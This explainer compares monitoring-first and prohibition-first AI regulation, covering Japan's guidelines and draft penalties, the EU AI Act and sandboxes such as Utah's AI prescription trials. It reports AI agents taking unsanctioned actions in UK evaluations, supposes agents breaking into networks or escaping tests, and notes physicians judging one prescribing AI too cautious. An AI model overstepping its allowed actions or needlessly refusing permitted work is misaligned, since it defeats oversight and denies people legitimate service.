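# Monitoring-first and prohibition-first regulation of AI when capabilities change fast

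## What monitoring-first and prohibition-first regulation mean

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by letting companies build and sell AI systems, watching what happens and changing the rules as evidence comes in, or by forbidding certain systems or uses in advance. The choice is hardest for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, because a new model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked, and lawmakers seldom know beforehand what they will be. Japan has mostly taken the first approach, while the European Union (EU) has taken the second for a short list of practices. California requires developers to report on their most capable models but forbids none of them.

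Under monitoring-first regulation, the law allows an activity by default, and authorities gather information, then tighten the rules when evidence of harm appears. Under prohibition-first regulation, the law forbids named practices or systems before anyone has shown harm, and lifting the ban requires a decision. The two differ in what the law allows by default, who has to prove what, and when the state may step in.

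### Defaults, proof and timing

The default determines what is allowed while nobody knows whether a technology is dangerous. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that innovation should proceed "unless and until it demonstrably causes harm", and he describes this as a way of allocating burdens, not as hostility to law. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* sets out the opposite default. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. If the evidence stayed inconclusive for twenty years, developing superintelligence would remain legal throughout under Dickinson's rule and illegal under the signatories' rule.

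The default determines who carries the burden of proof. Prohibition-first regulation draws on the precautionary principle. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) says that when an activity threatens health or the environment, its proponents should carry the burden of proof rather than the public, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. *Regulating AI* (2026), an analysis of US state committee reports on AI, presents this principle as an alternative to the outlook of the reports, whose writers hardly considered slowing or refusing AI. A practical reason for putting the burden on providers is that they know more about their models than regulators do, as *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes in a review of proposals to do so. One of these proposals would have a provider submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system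 meets the regulator's standard.

A list of banned practices shifts only part of the burden of proof. The authority must still prove that a firm engaged in one of them, but it need not prove that such practices are dangerous enough to stop, because the legislature decided that when it wrote the list.

People who share a permissive default disagree about what counts as evidence, and the timing of regulation depends heavily on the answer. Dickinson wants legal responses to come "after the harm, not before the idea". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, adopts the motto "trust but verify" and counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as evidence alongside observed harm. The difference is modest for small and frequent harms but may be decisive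 for very large ones, because a rule that requires observed harm would take effect only after a disaster had happened.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, and each law sets its own threshold. For example, a model could help a small group make and release a pathogen that kills thousands of people. A precursor is an observable event or measurement that makes a later catastrophe more likely or shows a route to it. In this example, a precursor could be a trial in which untrained people get much further towards making the pathogen with the model's help than without it. Evaluators call this kind of trial human uplift testing, and lawmakers rarely ask for it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer,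 a sample that excludes the United States and China. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, only two named human uplift testing.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Schwab and colleagues mention a likely source of examples. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had taken unsanctioned action on nineteen occasions across ten evaluation runs. If an agent breaks into a real company's network during a test but does no lasting damage, that is a near miss. It is probably also a precursor, because the same behaviour in a more capable agent could cause serious harm.

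### How both differ from licensing and liability

Licensing and liability law are older legal instruments that are easily confused with these approaches. Under licensing, people may not carry out an activity until an agency approves their application. Liability law allows the activity but makes those who cause injury pay for it.

| | What does the law allow by default? | Who must prove what? | When may the state act? |
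|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring-first regulation | The activity | Authorities must show harm or danger | Once they have that evidence |
| Prohibition-first regulation | Everything except the named practices or systems | Those who want the ban lifted must make the case for lifting it | On a breach, before any harm |
| Licensing | Nothing until the agency approves the applicant | Each applicant must show that its product meets the standard | Before release, and later by withdrawing the licence |
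| Liability | The activity | The injured party must prove harm and its cause, and often fault | After the injury, through a court |

A licensing agency decides case by case, so one firm may sell while its rival may not. Under an outright ban, no firm may sell until the rule changes. The distinction is less clear in practice because many bans have exceptions. Schwab and colleagues class 90 percent of the EU's prohibitions as conditional. Licensing also gives an agency's staff reason to be more cautious than the public interest requires, which Dickinson illustrates with the US Food and Drug Administration. The public blames the agency if it approves a drug that turns out to be harmful, but when it delays a good drug, the patients who would have benefited are scattered and mostly invisible. An agency that licensed AI models would presumably face the same incentives, as would an official deciding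 whether to lift a ban.

Liability has the opposite weakness. *The Law-Following AI Framework (2025)*, a review of a proposal to build AI agents that obey the law, lists reasons why lawsuits and penalties after the fact may fall short: unlawful conduct can be hard to detect, legal immunities can block a claim, and a company can arrange its affairs so that it has no money to pay damages. The proposal would therefore require certification before some high-risk deployments, above all in government, and keep liability as a second layer. In a catastrophe, the damages could exceed any developer's assets.

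A court can also act only when someone brings a claim, whereas a monitoring authority can ask questions before anyone has been injured and use the answers to change the rule for everyone. Dickinson shares the monitoring camp's default but does not belong to it, because he wants judges to apply old, general doctrines such as negligence and fraud to new cases. He opposes most statutes aimed at a specific technology.

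### Binding or voluntary, watching or forbidding

Monitoring-first and prohibition-first regulation can each take the form of hard law or soft law. Hard law consists of binding rules backed by orders, fines or other penalties. Soft law is guidance that people can ignore without legal penalty.

| | Watching | Forbidding |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires reports of critical safety incidents | Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans practices such as social scoring |
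| **Voluntary** | Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | A developer's pledge to pause work on a model that reaches a stated danger level |

Japan's guidelines carry no direct penalties, but Yoshinaga (2025) argues in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* that companies tend to follow them anyway because they fear reputational damage or stricter rules later. SB 53 is legally binding and applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but developers may keep building as long as they report as required. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 5 bans certain practices but leaves the underlying technology legal.

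The pledge to pause differs from the others because the developer writes the rule, judges whether the model has reached the danger level, and may revise the pledge when it becomes inconvenient. It is also a threshold ban, a prohibition or duty to stop that takes effect only at a stated danger level. Governments also issue prohibitions without legal force. Schwab and colleagues found ethics principles in the United Arab Emirates that categorically rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people, but these are advisory. Across their whole sample, only 22 percent of provisions were in binding law. A country can therefore appear strict, with a long list of things that AI must never do, while placing no developer under an enforceable duty.

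### The Collingridge dilemma

The choice between monitoring and prohibition is an instance of a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a technology's early stages, people can still control it, but they cannot know enough about its harmful consequences "to warrant controlling its development". By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (both quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

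The effects of a new technology are hard to foresee because it is still changing and because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, they become evident only as firms deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. That same process makes the technology harder to control. In the introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Andrew Askland describes technologies that become "locked in" through their connections to other systems, so that switching is impractical even when a better design is obvious.

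Some AI models fit the pattern better than others. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, even if many customers object. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies.

In Collingridge's dilemma, monitoring-first regulators wait for knowledge and risk acting when control has become difficult, while prohibition-first legislators act when control is easy and risk forbidding the wrong thing. Collingridge himself wanted decisions to be corrigible, that is, easy to reverse once they prove wrong, rather than for society simply to pick a side. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often reduce his advice to monitoring and a continual search for error, when he also proposed to keep several technical options open, to limit how deeply any one of them becomes entrenched, and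 to prefer technologies whose performance tolerates mistakes. On this view, monitoring is of little use unless someone has also kept the technology changeable. By the same test, a ban is less risky if the legislature can lift it quickly.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem concerns the speed of legal institutions. It differs from Collingridge's dilemma, which would remain even if parliaments could act overnight, because they would still lack early knowledge. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that technologies are developing ever faster while the legal means of overseeing them are, "if anything, slowing down". He describes gridlocked legislatures, slow courts and "ossified" regulation, in which the build-up of required analyses and legal challenges makes agencies reluctant to write or revise rules. As a result, he argues, some problems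 fall under obsolete rules and others escape meaningful oversight.

Detailed rules written in advance are especially likely to become obsolete. Askland repeats an example from Marchant, in which the US Congress tied a set of clean-air requirements to the existing ozone standard, even though the same statute required the environmental agency to revise that standard periodically. When the standard changed, the requirements stopped making sense. Bans become outdated in the same way. In 1958 Congress prohibited any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, at a time when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. They later found that a large share of chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress did not narrow the ban until 1996.

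Monitoring-first regulation avoids that trap when gathering information but runs into the pacing problem when acting on it. Reports may reach an authority within days, but if the authority needs a new statute to act on them, its response has to wait for the legislature. Dickinson, drawing on earlier legal scholarship, describes this as a choice between "reckless action" on too few facts and "paralysis". He proposes broad standards, such as a duty of reasonable care, that courts apply as facts emerge. A precise rule, such as a posted speed limit, gives people more certainty about what is allowed but takes more work to write and revise. Marchant prefers to change how rules are made and updated, through sunset clauses (under which a rule expires unless lawmakers renew it), compulsory periodic reviews and faster rule-making. Bommasani and colleagues likewise advise policymakers to include a way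 to change the thresholds that decide which models a law covers, and to replace the underlying measure if it stops tracking what matters.

### Why neither approach is pure

A ban does nothing about a breach that nobody notices, so a legislature that forbids something without assigning anyone to look for breaches largely leaves their discovery to chance. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI in their twenty jurisdictions, and 56 percent of them do not specify who would detect a violation. Of the remainder, more than half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14 percent, or about eight prohibitions, specify an outside monitor. The gap is most common among absolute prohibitions, 27 of 39 of which specify no means of detection. These figures describe legal texts, not practice. Police and regulators may find breaches that no text requires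 them to look for, and authorities in the EU can act on their own initiative or on a complaint.

A ban's target also affects how much monitoring it needs and when. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 address a use of AI and only 24 address a capability. Evaluators can test for a capability before release, but a forbidden use becomes visible only when somebody attempts it. In this respect many bans, like monitoring, operate after the fact. None of the 127 takes effect at a defined level of capability, and a ban that did would depend on measurement from the start.

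Conversely, monitoring bodies often lack enforcement power. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, and according to Schwab and colleagues only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK institute tests models that companies choose to submit and publishes findings, but it cannot compel a developer to change anything. Such a body may well detect a precursor of catastrophe and then have to persuade someone else to respond. Monitoring-first regulation, as its defenders describe it, includes tightening rules, so an authority needs the power to stop something, even if it seldom uses that power.

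The disagreement is therefore about order and emphasis. For catastrophic risk, the right order depends on whether the response lag, the time from the first observable signal to a measure that reduces the risk, is shorter than the time from that signal to the catastrophe. If it is, a government can monitor first, provided that someone is looking for the signal and has the power to act on it. If it is not, only a rule already in force can help, and it then matters whether the evidence shows that legislators could have known enough to write the right one.

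## Japan's voluntary guidelines and the move towards penalties

Japan's monitoring-first regulation of AI has relied almost entirely on non-binding guidelines. Ministries publish them, companies decide how to follow them, and officials revise them as the technology changes. In November 2026 a government panel proposed binding duties and fines for the providers of the most capable models, partly because some companies had not cooperated with official inquiries. The proposal is a draft, and parliament has not yet received a bill.

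### How agile governance works

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) explained the reasoning behind this system in a series of reports called *Governance Innovation*, starting in 2020. Because of the pacing problem, and because companies know their own software better than officials do, METI wanted laws to set goals, such as a level of safety, and let companies choose how to meet them, as long as they could explain and justify their choices.

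In its second report, in 2021, the ministry turned this into a cycle and called it agile governance. A company analyses its circumstances and the risks its system creates, sets goals, and designs technical controls and internal rules to meet them. It then runs the system, tells those affected what it is doing, and monitors the results against the goals. If the results fall short, it changes the controls. From time to time it also checks whether its goals still suit its circumstances. For example, a bank that uses a model to screen loan applications might retrain the model after a run of complaints. If it later lets an AI agent approve loans alone, it has to reconsider which errors it can tolerate.

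Governments can apply the same cycle to their guidelines and laws. The goals need not be voluntary, since a government could fine companies that miss a goal and still let them choose how to meet it. But Japan's officials used the idea mainly to avoid writing binding rules in advance. The Cabinet Office's *Skeleton of the New AI Guidelines for Business*, an early draft, contrasts agile governance with uniform prior regulation and calls for flexible improvement that uses the private sector's knowledge.

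### The AI Guidelines for Business

In April 2024, METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications combined and updated several older guidelines to form the AI Guidelines for Business, Japan's main AI guidance for companies. Iino (2024), in *On the AI Guidelines for Business (Version 1.0)*, traces it back to 2017 guidelines on developing AI, 2019 guidelines on using it and 2022 guidelines on governing it inside companies.

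The Guidelines address companies that develop AI, provide it to others or use it in their work. The national research institute AIST (2025) lists ten principles that apply to all of them: human-centred AI, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education, fair competition and innovation. More specific requests depend on a company's role. Providers should keep to the range of uses the developer set, deal with vulnerabilities and bias, and tell customers what to watch out for. Users should stay within the uses the provider planned for and, as far as they can, pass on information about failures. Companies that work with advanced systems should also follow the principles of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 agreed in 2023 under Japan's presidency.

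The ministries have revised the Guidelines about once a year, releasing version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 in March 2026, and plan the next edition for March 2027. According to *AI Guidelines for Business to Be Updated Next March* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026), a panel of experts began work on that edition on 30 October with a proposal to reorganise the measures for AI agents and robots. The measures, listed separately for developers, providers and users, include giving an agent only the permissions it needs and being able to stop it when something goes wrong.

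A yearly revision is fast for a government but slower than the change the government describes. In its AI plan of July 2026, the cabinet wrote that the situation had "once again changed significantly" within six months.

Ignoring the Guidelines carries no penalty, but other laws still apply to what a company does with AI. In *On the Approach to AI Regulation: Summary* (2024), the government's AI Strategy Team expected the laws that govern particular industries to deal with most high-risk uses, but noted that some critical infrastructure had no such law. Privacy law applies across industries. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026) reports that parliament revised it on 10 July 2026 to make personal data easier to use for developing AI while adding safeguards against misuse. These safeguards include a surcharge based on what a company was paid for the violation.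 The conditions for the surcharge include a lack of reasonable care, significant harm and more than 1,000 people affected, according to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated*.

Laws of this kind mostly apply once somebody uses AI for something. At a government working group meeting in October 2026, one participant pointed out that industry laws do not cover the development and testing of models. That is a serious omission for frontier models, because a developer may discover a dangerous ability months before any customer does, and a precursor of catastrophe could well appear first in the developer's own tests.

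### The AI Promotion Act and its powers

Parliament passed Japan's first law specifically on AI, usually called the AI Promotion Act, on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Cabinet Office's introductory page, *Act on the Promotion of Research, Development and Utilisation of AI-Related Technology*, gives two reasons for the law: Japan lagged in developing and using AI, and many people were anxious about the risks. The Act set up an AI policy headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, and required the government to adopt a national plan.

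The plan contains the Act's version of agile governance, a plan-do-check-act cycle in which officials are to set out measures, carry them out, check the results and adjust. The supplementary provisions extend this idea to the law itself by requiring the government to review how the Act is working and take any necessary measures.

Under Article 16, the government collects information on how companies develop and use AI, and analyses cases in which improper or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights. Based on its findings, it can give companies guidance, advice and information, and take "other necessary measures". Article 7 asks businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy. White & Case note in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* that the Act has no monetary penalties. A court would not punish a company for refusing to answer an inquiry or for ignoring the government's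 advice.

Under Article 13, the government also issues guidelines on the proper development and use of AI, separate from the ministries' Guidelines for Business. According to Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026), the guidelines apply to overseas companies that provide or use AI services in Japan, but they set no mandatory standards and do not define what counts as appropriate. Each company is to choose measures that suit its role and circumstances. This makes the guidelines adaptable, but an official who thinks a developer has done too little has no fixed standard to cite.

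### Agents, cyberattacks and the AI Safety Institute

The cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025 and had a second ready about seven months later. Much of the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) is about AI agents. The government wants them used throughout industry and public administration, partly because Japan is short of workers, and it repeats its aim of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

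The same plan warns that an AI agent could autonomously find weaknesses in a computer system, devise an attack, carry it out and revise its methods. It also warns that agents would make it harder to say who is responsible for a decision. The plan calls for "responsible agile governance", which supplements the measures under the Act with technical controls built into products and better management inside organisations. To defend against cyberattacks, it recommends that organisations use frontier models to find and repair weaknesses sooner.

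Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) evaluates models and has published guidance on evaluating AI systems and on red teaming, a form of adversarial testing. The government founded it in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, following the international AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Under the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Guidelines under the AI Act*, AISI would carry out technical evaluations based on the guidelines as part of the government's agile response to risk. But AISI, like the UK institute, has had no power to make a developer change a model.

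The budget also suggests where the government's priorities lie. White & Case report 1.1 billion yen for AI governance and more than 387.3 billion yen for one project to develop a model for robots and other machines. The two sums need not be close, because testing models costs much less than building them, but a monitoring-first system depends on people who can judge what a new model can do.

### How companies have responded

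Yoshinaga argues that Japanese companies follow voluntary rules to protect their reputations, which gives some reason to expect this system to work. However, in November 2026 the Cabinet Office's working group on AI legislation recorded that some companies had not cooperated with the government's inquiries under Article 16. It did not identify the companies or the inquiries. At the group's first meeting, participants had said that voluntary information gathering works in some places and not in others.

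The two accounts are compatible. A company's reputation suffers only if other people learn what it did, so a refusal that the government keeps confidential does it little harm. A public scandal creates more pressure, and Japan's request to X in early 2026 over images made by its chatbot Grok came amid worldwide attention. The refusals also concern inquiries, a narrower matter than the Guidelines, and do not show how thousands of ordinary businesses behave when they buy an AI system and decide how to supervise it.

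Reports under the Hiroshima Process give a more public view of the large developers. Since 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has published companies' answers to a common set of questions about how they find and manage risks, which lets readers compare companies' procedures. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. But companies choose whether to take part and write the answers themselves, and the answers mostly describe procedures. A government that wanted to know whether a particular model had broken out of a test last month would need to ask the developer directly.

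The economic benefits of light rules are also unproven so far. The Second AI Basic Plan acknowledges that, by 2025, Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in its rate of AI use and in private investment. The Act was only months old, so this is little evidence against it. But Japan had relied on voluntary guidelines for years before the Act, and they had evidently not been enough to close the gap.

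### The draft amendment of November 2026

The review moved quickly. The working group first met on 28 October 2026, discussed a draft with six AI companies on 11 November and circulated an outline on 18 November. Jiji Press (2026) reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* that a government panel outlined a draft bill on 27 November and that the government wanted to finalise it early. Parliament could take up the bill in the session that normally opens in mid-January.

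*AI Act Review: Safety Duties and Orders Backed by Penalties* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026) describes in detail the papers and minutes that record the group's reasoning. The group's secretariat distinguished AI systems above a certain level of capability from all others, and a few specified risks from all others. It saw a strong need for binding law only where a highly capable system poses one of the specified risks. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else, including most misconduct by users.

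Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Act Review Outline* (2026) sets out what the group proposed a week later. The specified risks are the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI that seriously disrupts society. The duties would apply equally to Japanese and foreign providers whose models could be central to causing such harm and whose services have a certain level of use in Japan. The group was inclined to exclude specialised systems that pose little risk, and was wary of placing the same duties on companies that only build another provider's model into their own products.

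| | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | Draft amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Voluntary | Compulsory for the most capable models |
| Reports of serious harm | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Official inquiries | No penalty for refusing | Penalty for refusing |
| Government's response | Guidance and advice | Recommendations, then binding orders |
| Penalty for ignoring the response | None | Yes, for disobeying an order |

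The outline did not set the required level of capability. According to the group's papers, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and California's threshold is ten times higher. At the first meeting, one participant expected the computing power needed for a given ability to fall, and wanted to classify models by measured capabilities as well as by computing power. That would make the law slower to become outdated, but it would also give AISI much more work, and the outline does propose a larger role for the institute.

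*Japan Plans to Amend Its AI Act* (ITHome, 2026) relayed more detail about the safety duty from the Kyodo news agency at the end of the month. Kyodo reported that providers would have to make their models refuse questions about topics such as how to carry out cyberattacks or produce biological weapons. They would also have to prevent their AI from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers. If the government found a provider's measures inadequate, it would first recommend improvements, then issue an order and finally impose a penalty. These rules would not apply to people who only use AI.

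According to Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, a company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), and individuals could face up to a year in prison. The government could also inspect companies' premises, punish false reports and publish the names of companies that did not comply. The maximum fine is below California's $1 million and far below the EU's, which for the comparable duties is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide sales. A large developer could easily pay 100 million yen. It might well worry more about being named, since making its refusal public would create the reputational pressure that the present system lacks.

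Penalties would be what the group calls indirect. A company would be punished for withholding information or defying the government, not simply for having poor safety measures or for developing or using AI. The group considered it inappropriate to regulate the development and use of AI as such, and saw no need to change the basic policy of promoting both. The amendment would therefore make Japan's rules binding without turning them into prohibitions. The duty to make models refuse certain questions comes closest to a ban, but it would only limit what a provider may offer, and the model itself would remain legal.

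Officials and the working group wanted to act now because concern about cyberattacks, weapons and unexpected behaviour had grown during 2026, and because California and the EU had already placed duties on developers. Above all, the group considered it essential that the government could quickly obtain information when serious harm had occurred or seemed likely, and the refusals had shown that it could not count on this. *Japan Considers Penalties for Frontier AI Running Out of Control* (ITHome, 2026), again relaying Kyodo, described the aim as to be able to act against malicious companies that refuse to consult with the government.

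The wording about likely harm is important for catastrophic risk because it would let officials demand a report before any harm occurs. Participants at the first meeting had noted that Article 16 applies only after an infringement, and asked whether the government should be able to demand reports when there was only a danger of one. But companies would have to report unprompted only after serious harm had occurred. If an agent escaped from a test and someone stopped it before it did serious harm, the company would not have to report the escape, though officials could demand the details if they heard about it.

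The companies disagreed about mandatory reporting. Google wanted any reporting duty limited to events that had caused serious damage in Japan, and opposed duties that apply before a model's release. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted reports under the Hiroshima Process to count towards the legal duty. A regular risk report could include near misses and worrying test results, which would fall outside the incident reports Google favoured. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, was more concerned with protecting trade secrets and making sure foreign rivals bore the same burden.

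That last concern may be the hardest to address. Many of the most capable models come from American companies, and the Japanese government can most easily enforce orders against companies with staff and assets in Japan. The working group also discussed models with public weights and no identifiable developer, which leave no obvious recipient for recommendations or orders.

### Iteration or failure

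This can be read as agile governance working as its designers intended. The government began with light rules, used them, found a weakness and proposed to correct it. Officials had said from the start that they might. In the February 2025 interim report that led to the Act, the AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI regulation recommended that the government keep examining the rules in view of future risks, and the Act itself requires a review. The working group first met less than fourteen months after the Act took full effect, and a month later the panel had outlined a bill. The proposed correction is also narrow, since most companies would notice no change.

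However, people close to the government had proposed binding rules for frontier developers well before the Act existed. Tonomura, Okada and colleagues (2024), in *Draft on Legal Governance for Promoting Responsible AI*, drew up such rules, with penalties, for a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party in February 2024. Three of the five authors now sit on the working group. The party's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024) then recommended voluntary measures combined with the minimum necessary hard law. In May of that year the AI Strategy Team raised the possibility of a law for high-risk developers, and at a hearing of the study group Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary asked for a duty to notify the government of very high-risk models, according to minutes published by the Cabinet Office. The Act contained none of this. By May 2026 the ruling party was again discussing fines, according to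 MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026), which suggests that the government took more than two years to learn what some of its own advisers had already told it.

Waiting did have some benefits. Microsoft's representative had suggested following the United States in using a model's scale to measure risk, and if Japan had passed a law in 2024, it might well have done so. The working group can now also consider measured capabilities, knows more about agents, and can borrow from laws that California and the EU have already tried. Whether this was worth the delay depends on how much harm an unregulated frontier model could have done in the meantime.

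The evidence seems to fit both readings because they concern different parts of the cycle. Revising the rules went reasonably well, but observing the frontier developers did not, because the government depended on their consent and had no remedy when they withheld it. A binding duty to answer questions would have fixed this with little burden on anyone else, and the government could have included it in 2025 without deciding in advance which models were dangerous.

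The response lag is long even when measured from July 2026, when the cabinet described autonomous cyberattacks as a risk. A bill will reach parliament in January 2027 at the earliest. Parliament must then pass it, and officials must still decide which models it covers. By the time a binding rule reaches parliament, almost three years will have passed since the proposal of February 2024.

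## Regulatory sandboxes: trials under supervision

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a firm tests a product under relaxed or clarified rules. The firm gets permission or legal certainty, and in return it must report what happens. Japan's government could not count on frontier developers to answer its questions, and a sandbox makes answering a condition of taking part. Sandboxes fit monitoring-first regulation because officials can watch a product in use before settling on general rules. But many trials start from a rule that forbids the product, and these lift the ban gradually.

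### How a sandbox runs

A firm applies to a sandbox by describing its product, its intended users and the rule that blocks it. If officials accept the application, they decide what relief to offer. A waiver suspends a rule for that firm, while guidance explains how the authority interprets a rule that stays in force. The firm and the authority then agree on a plan that limits the trial, for instance to a maximum number of customers or months, and lists what the firm must measure. The authority supervises the trial and can stop it. At the end, one of them writes an exit report on the results.

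When a trial ends, the authority may extend it, let the regulatory relief lapse or admit the firm to the market under the ordinary rules. It can seldom change the law. Utah has run an AI sandbox since 2024. Its Office of AI Policy can adjust how a rule applies to one company, but only the legislature or the agency responsible for the rule can rewrite it, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A sandbox can therefore produce evidence sooner but do little about the pacing problem.

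### The UK, Japan, Spain and the EU

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the best-known sandbox in 2016, for financial firms. Japan's parliament created a scheme for all industries in 2018. Ministers approve short demonstrations with consenting participants after consulting a committee of experts. Spain set up its AI pilot by decree in 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and offered no waiver. Participants practised meeting the Act's coming requirements for high-risk systems, a category that includes uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

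| Sandbox | What a participant gets | Main use of the results |
|---|---|---|
| UK, finance | A restricted licence, guidance or a waiver | The firm's application for a full licence |
| Japan, all industries | Approval for a limited demonstration | The ministries' review of the rule |
| Spain, AI | Advice on meeting the AI Act's requirements | Compliance guides for other companies |
| EU AI Act, national sandboxes | Guidance, and protection from fines under the Act | Evidence that the system complies |

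Under Article 57 of the AI Act, authorities cannot fine a provider for breaching the Act during a trial if the provider follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith. The provider must still pay for any damage it causes to others. Authorities can suspend a trial if there is no adequate way to reduce a significant risk.

The Act originally required every member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted in June moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The EU published them on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and they took effect three days later, less than a week before the original deadline. Many countries would probably have missed the original deadline. In August 2025 only Spain had a sandbox running, five countries were setting one up, four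 had said they intended to and sixteen had announced no plans, according to figures from the European Parliament's research service cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Other countries may have opened sandboxes since then.

### Effects on firms, safety and rules

The best evidence on outcomes concerns funding. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) compared firms already in the UK sandbox with firms that entered in later groups. Comparing participants with other firms would have been misleading, because the FCA picks promising applicants. Entry raised the amount of capital a firm obtained by about 15 percent and its probability of raising any by about 50 percent. Participants were also more likely to survive and filed more patents.

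Cornelli and colleagues attribute the effect on funding partly to investors knowing more about a firm that the regulator has examined. If so, investors treat admission as a mark of quality, whether or not the regulator intends it. Utah tries to prevent this. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers a trial of AI prescriptions, bars the company from implying in its advertising that the state endorses its product.

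A firm's funding and survival are weak evidence of whether its customers are safer. No study of similar quality seems to compare harm to customers of sandbox firms with harm to customers of similar firms outside the sandbox. Such a study would be difficult, because trials are small and serious harm is usually rare.

The evidence on how sandboxes affect rules comes mostly from individual cases. In Japan, companies tested electric scooters on university campuses under the 2018 scheme, then on public roads under a different scheme, and parliament relaxed the traffic law for scooters in 2022. Spain's AI agency used the lessons from its pilot to write guides for companies. The trials probably helped in both cases, but Japan might have changed its law anyway, and guides can explain a requirement without showing whether it makes anyone safer.

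### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Nolla Health, a US company, began a one-year trial in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the system chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It is not allowed to prescribe oral drugs, and it must block or refer certain patients, including minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

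Supervision loosens in stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's announcement. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it. For up to 500 more patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. From then on, a physician checks a 10 percent sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a physician. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports daily reviews followed by a weekly sample, but the state's own description agrees with ABC News that the sample is monthly.

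To advance, the company needs 95 percent agreement between the system and physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. This works like a small threshold ban, since the system automatically loses its autonomy at a level of harm agreed on beforehand.

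The waiver covers only state rules on professional practice. Patients can still sue, and the company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. Federal law still applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in an earlier Utah trial, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

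In that earlier trial, an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases in the first five months, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When it declined to renew, physicians thought it too cautious 31 percent of the time. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, so the state has begun an independent review. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that about three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit. The state had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

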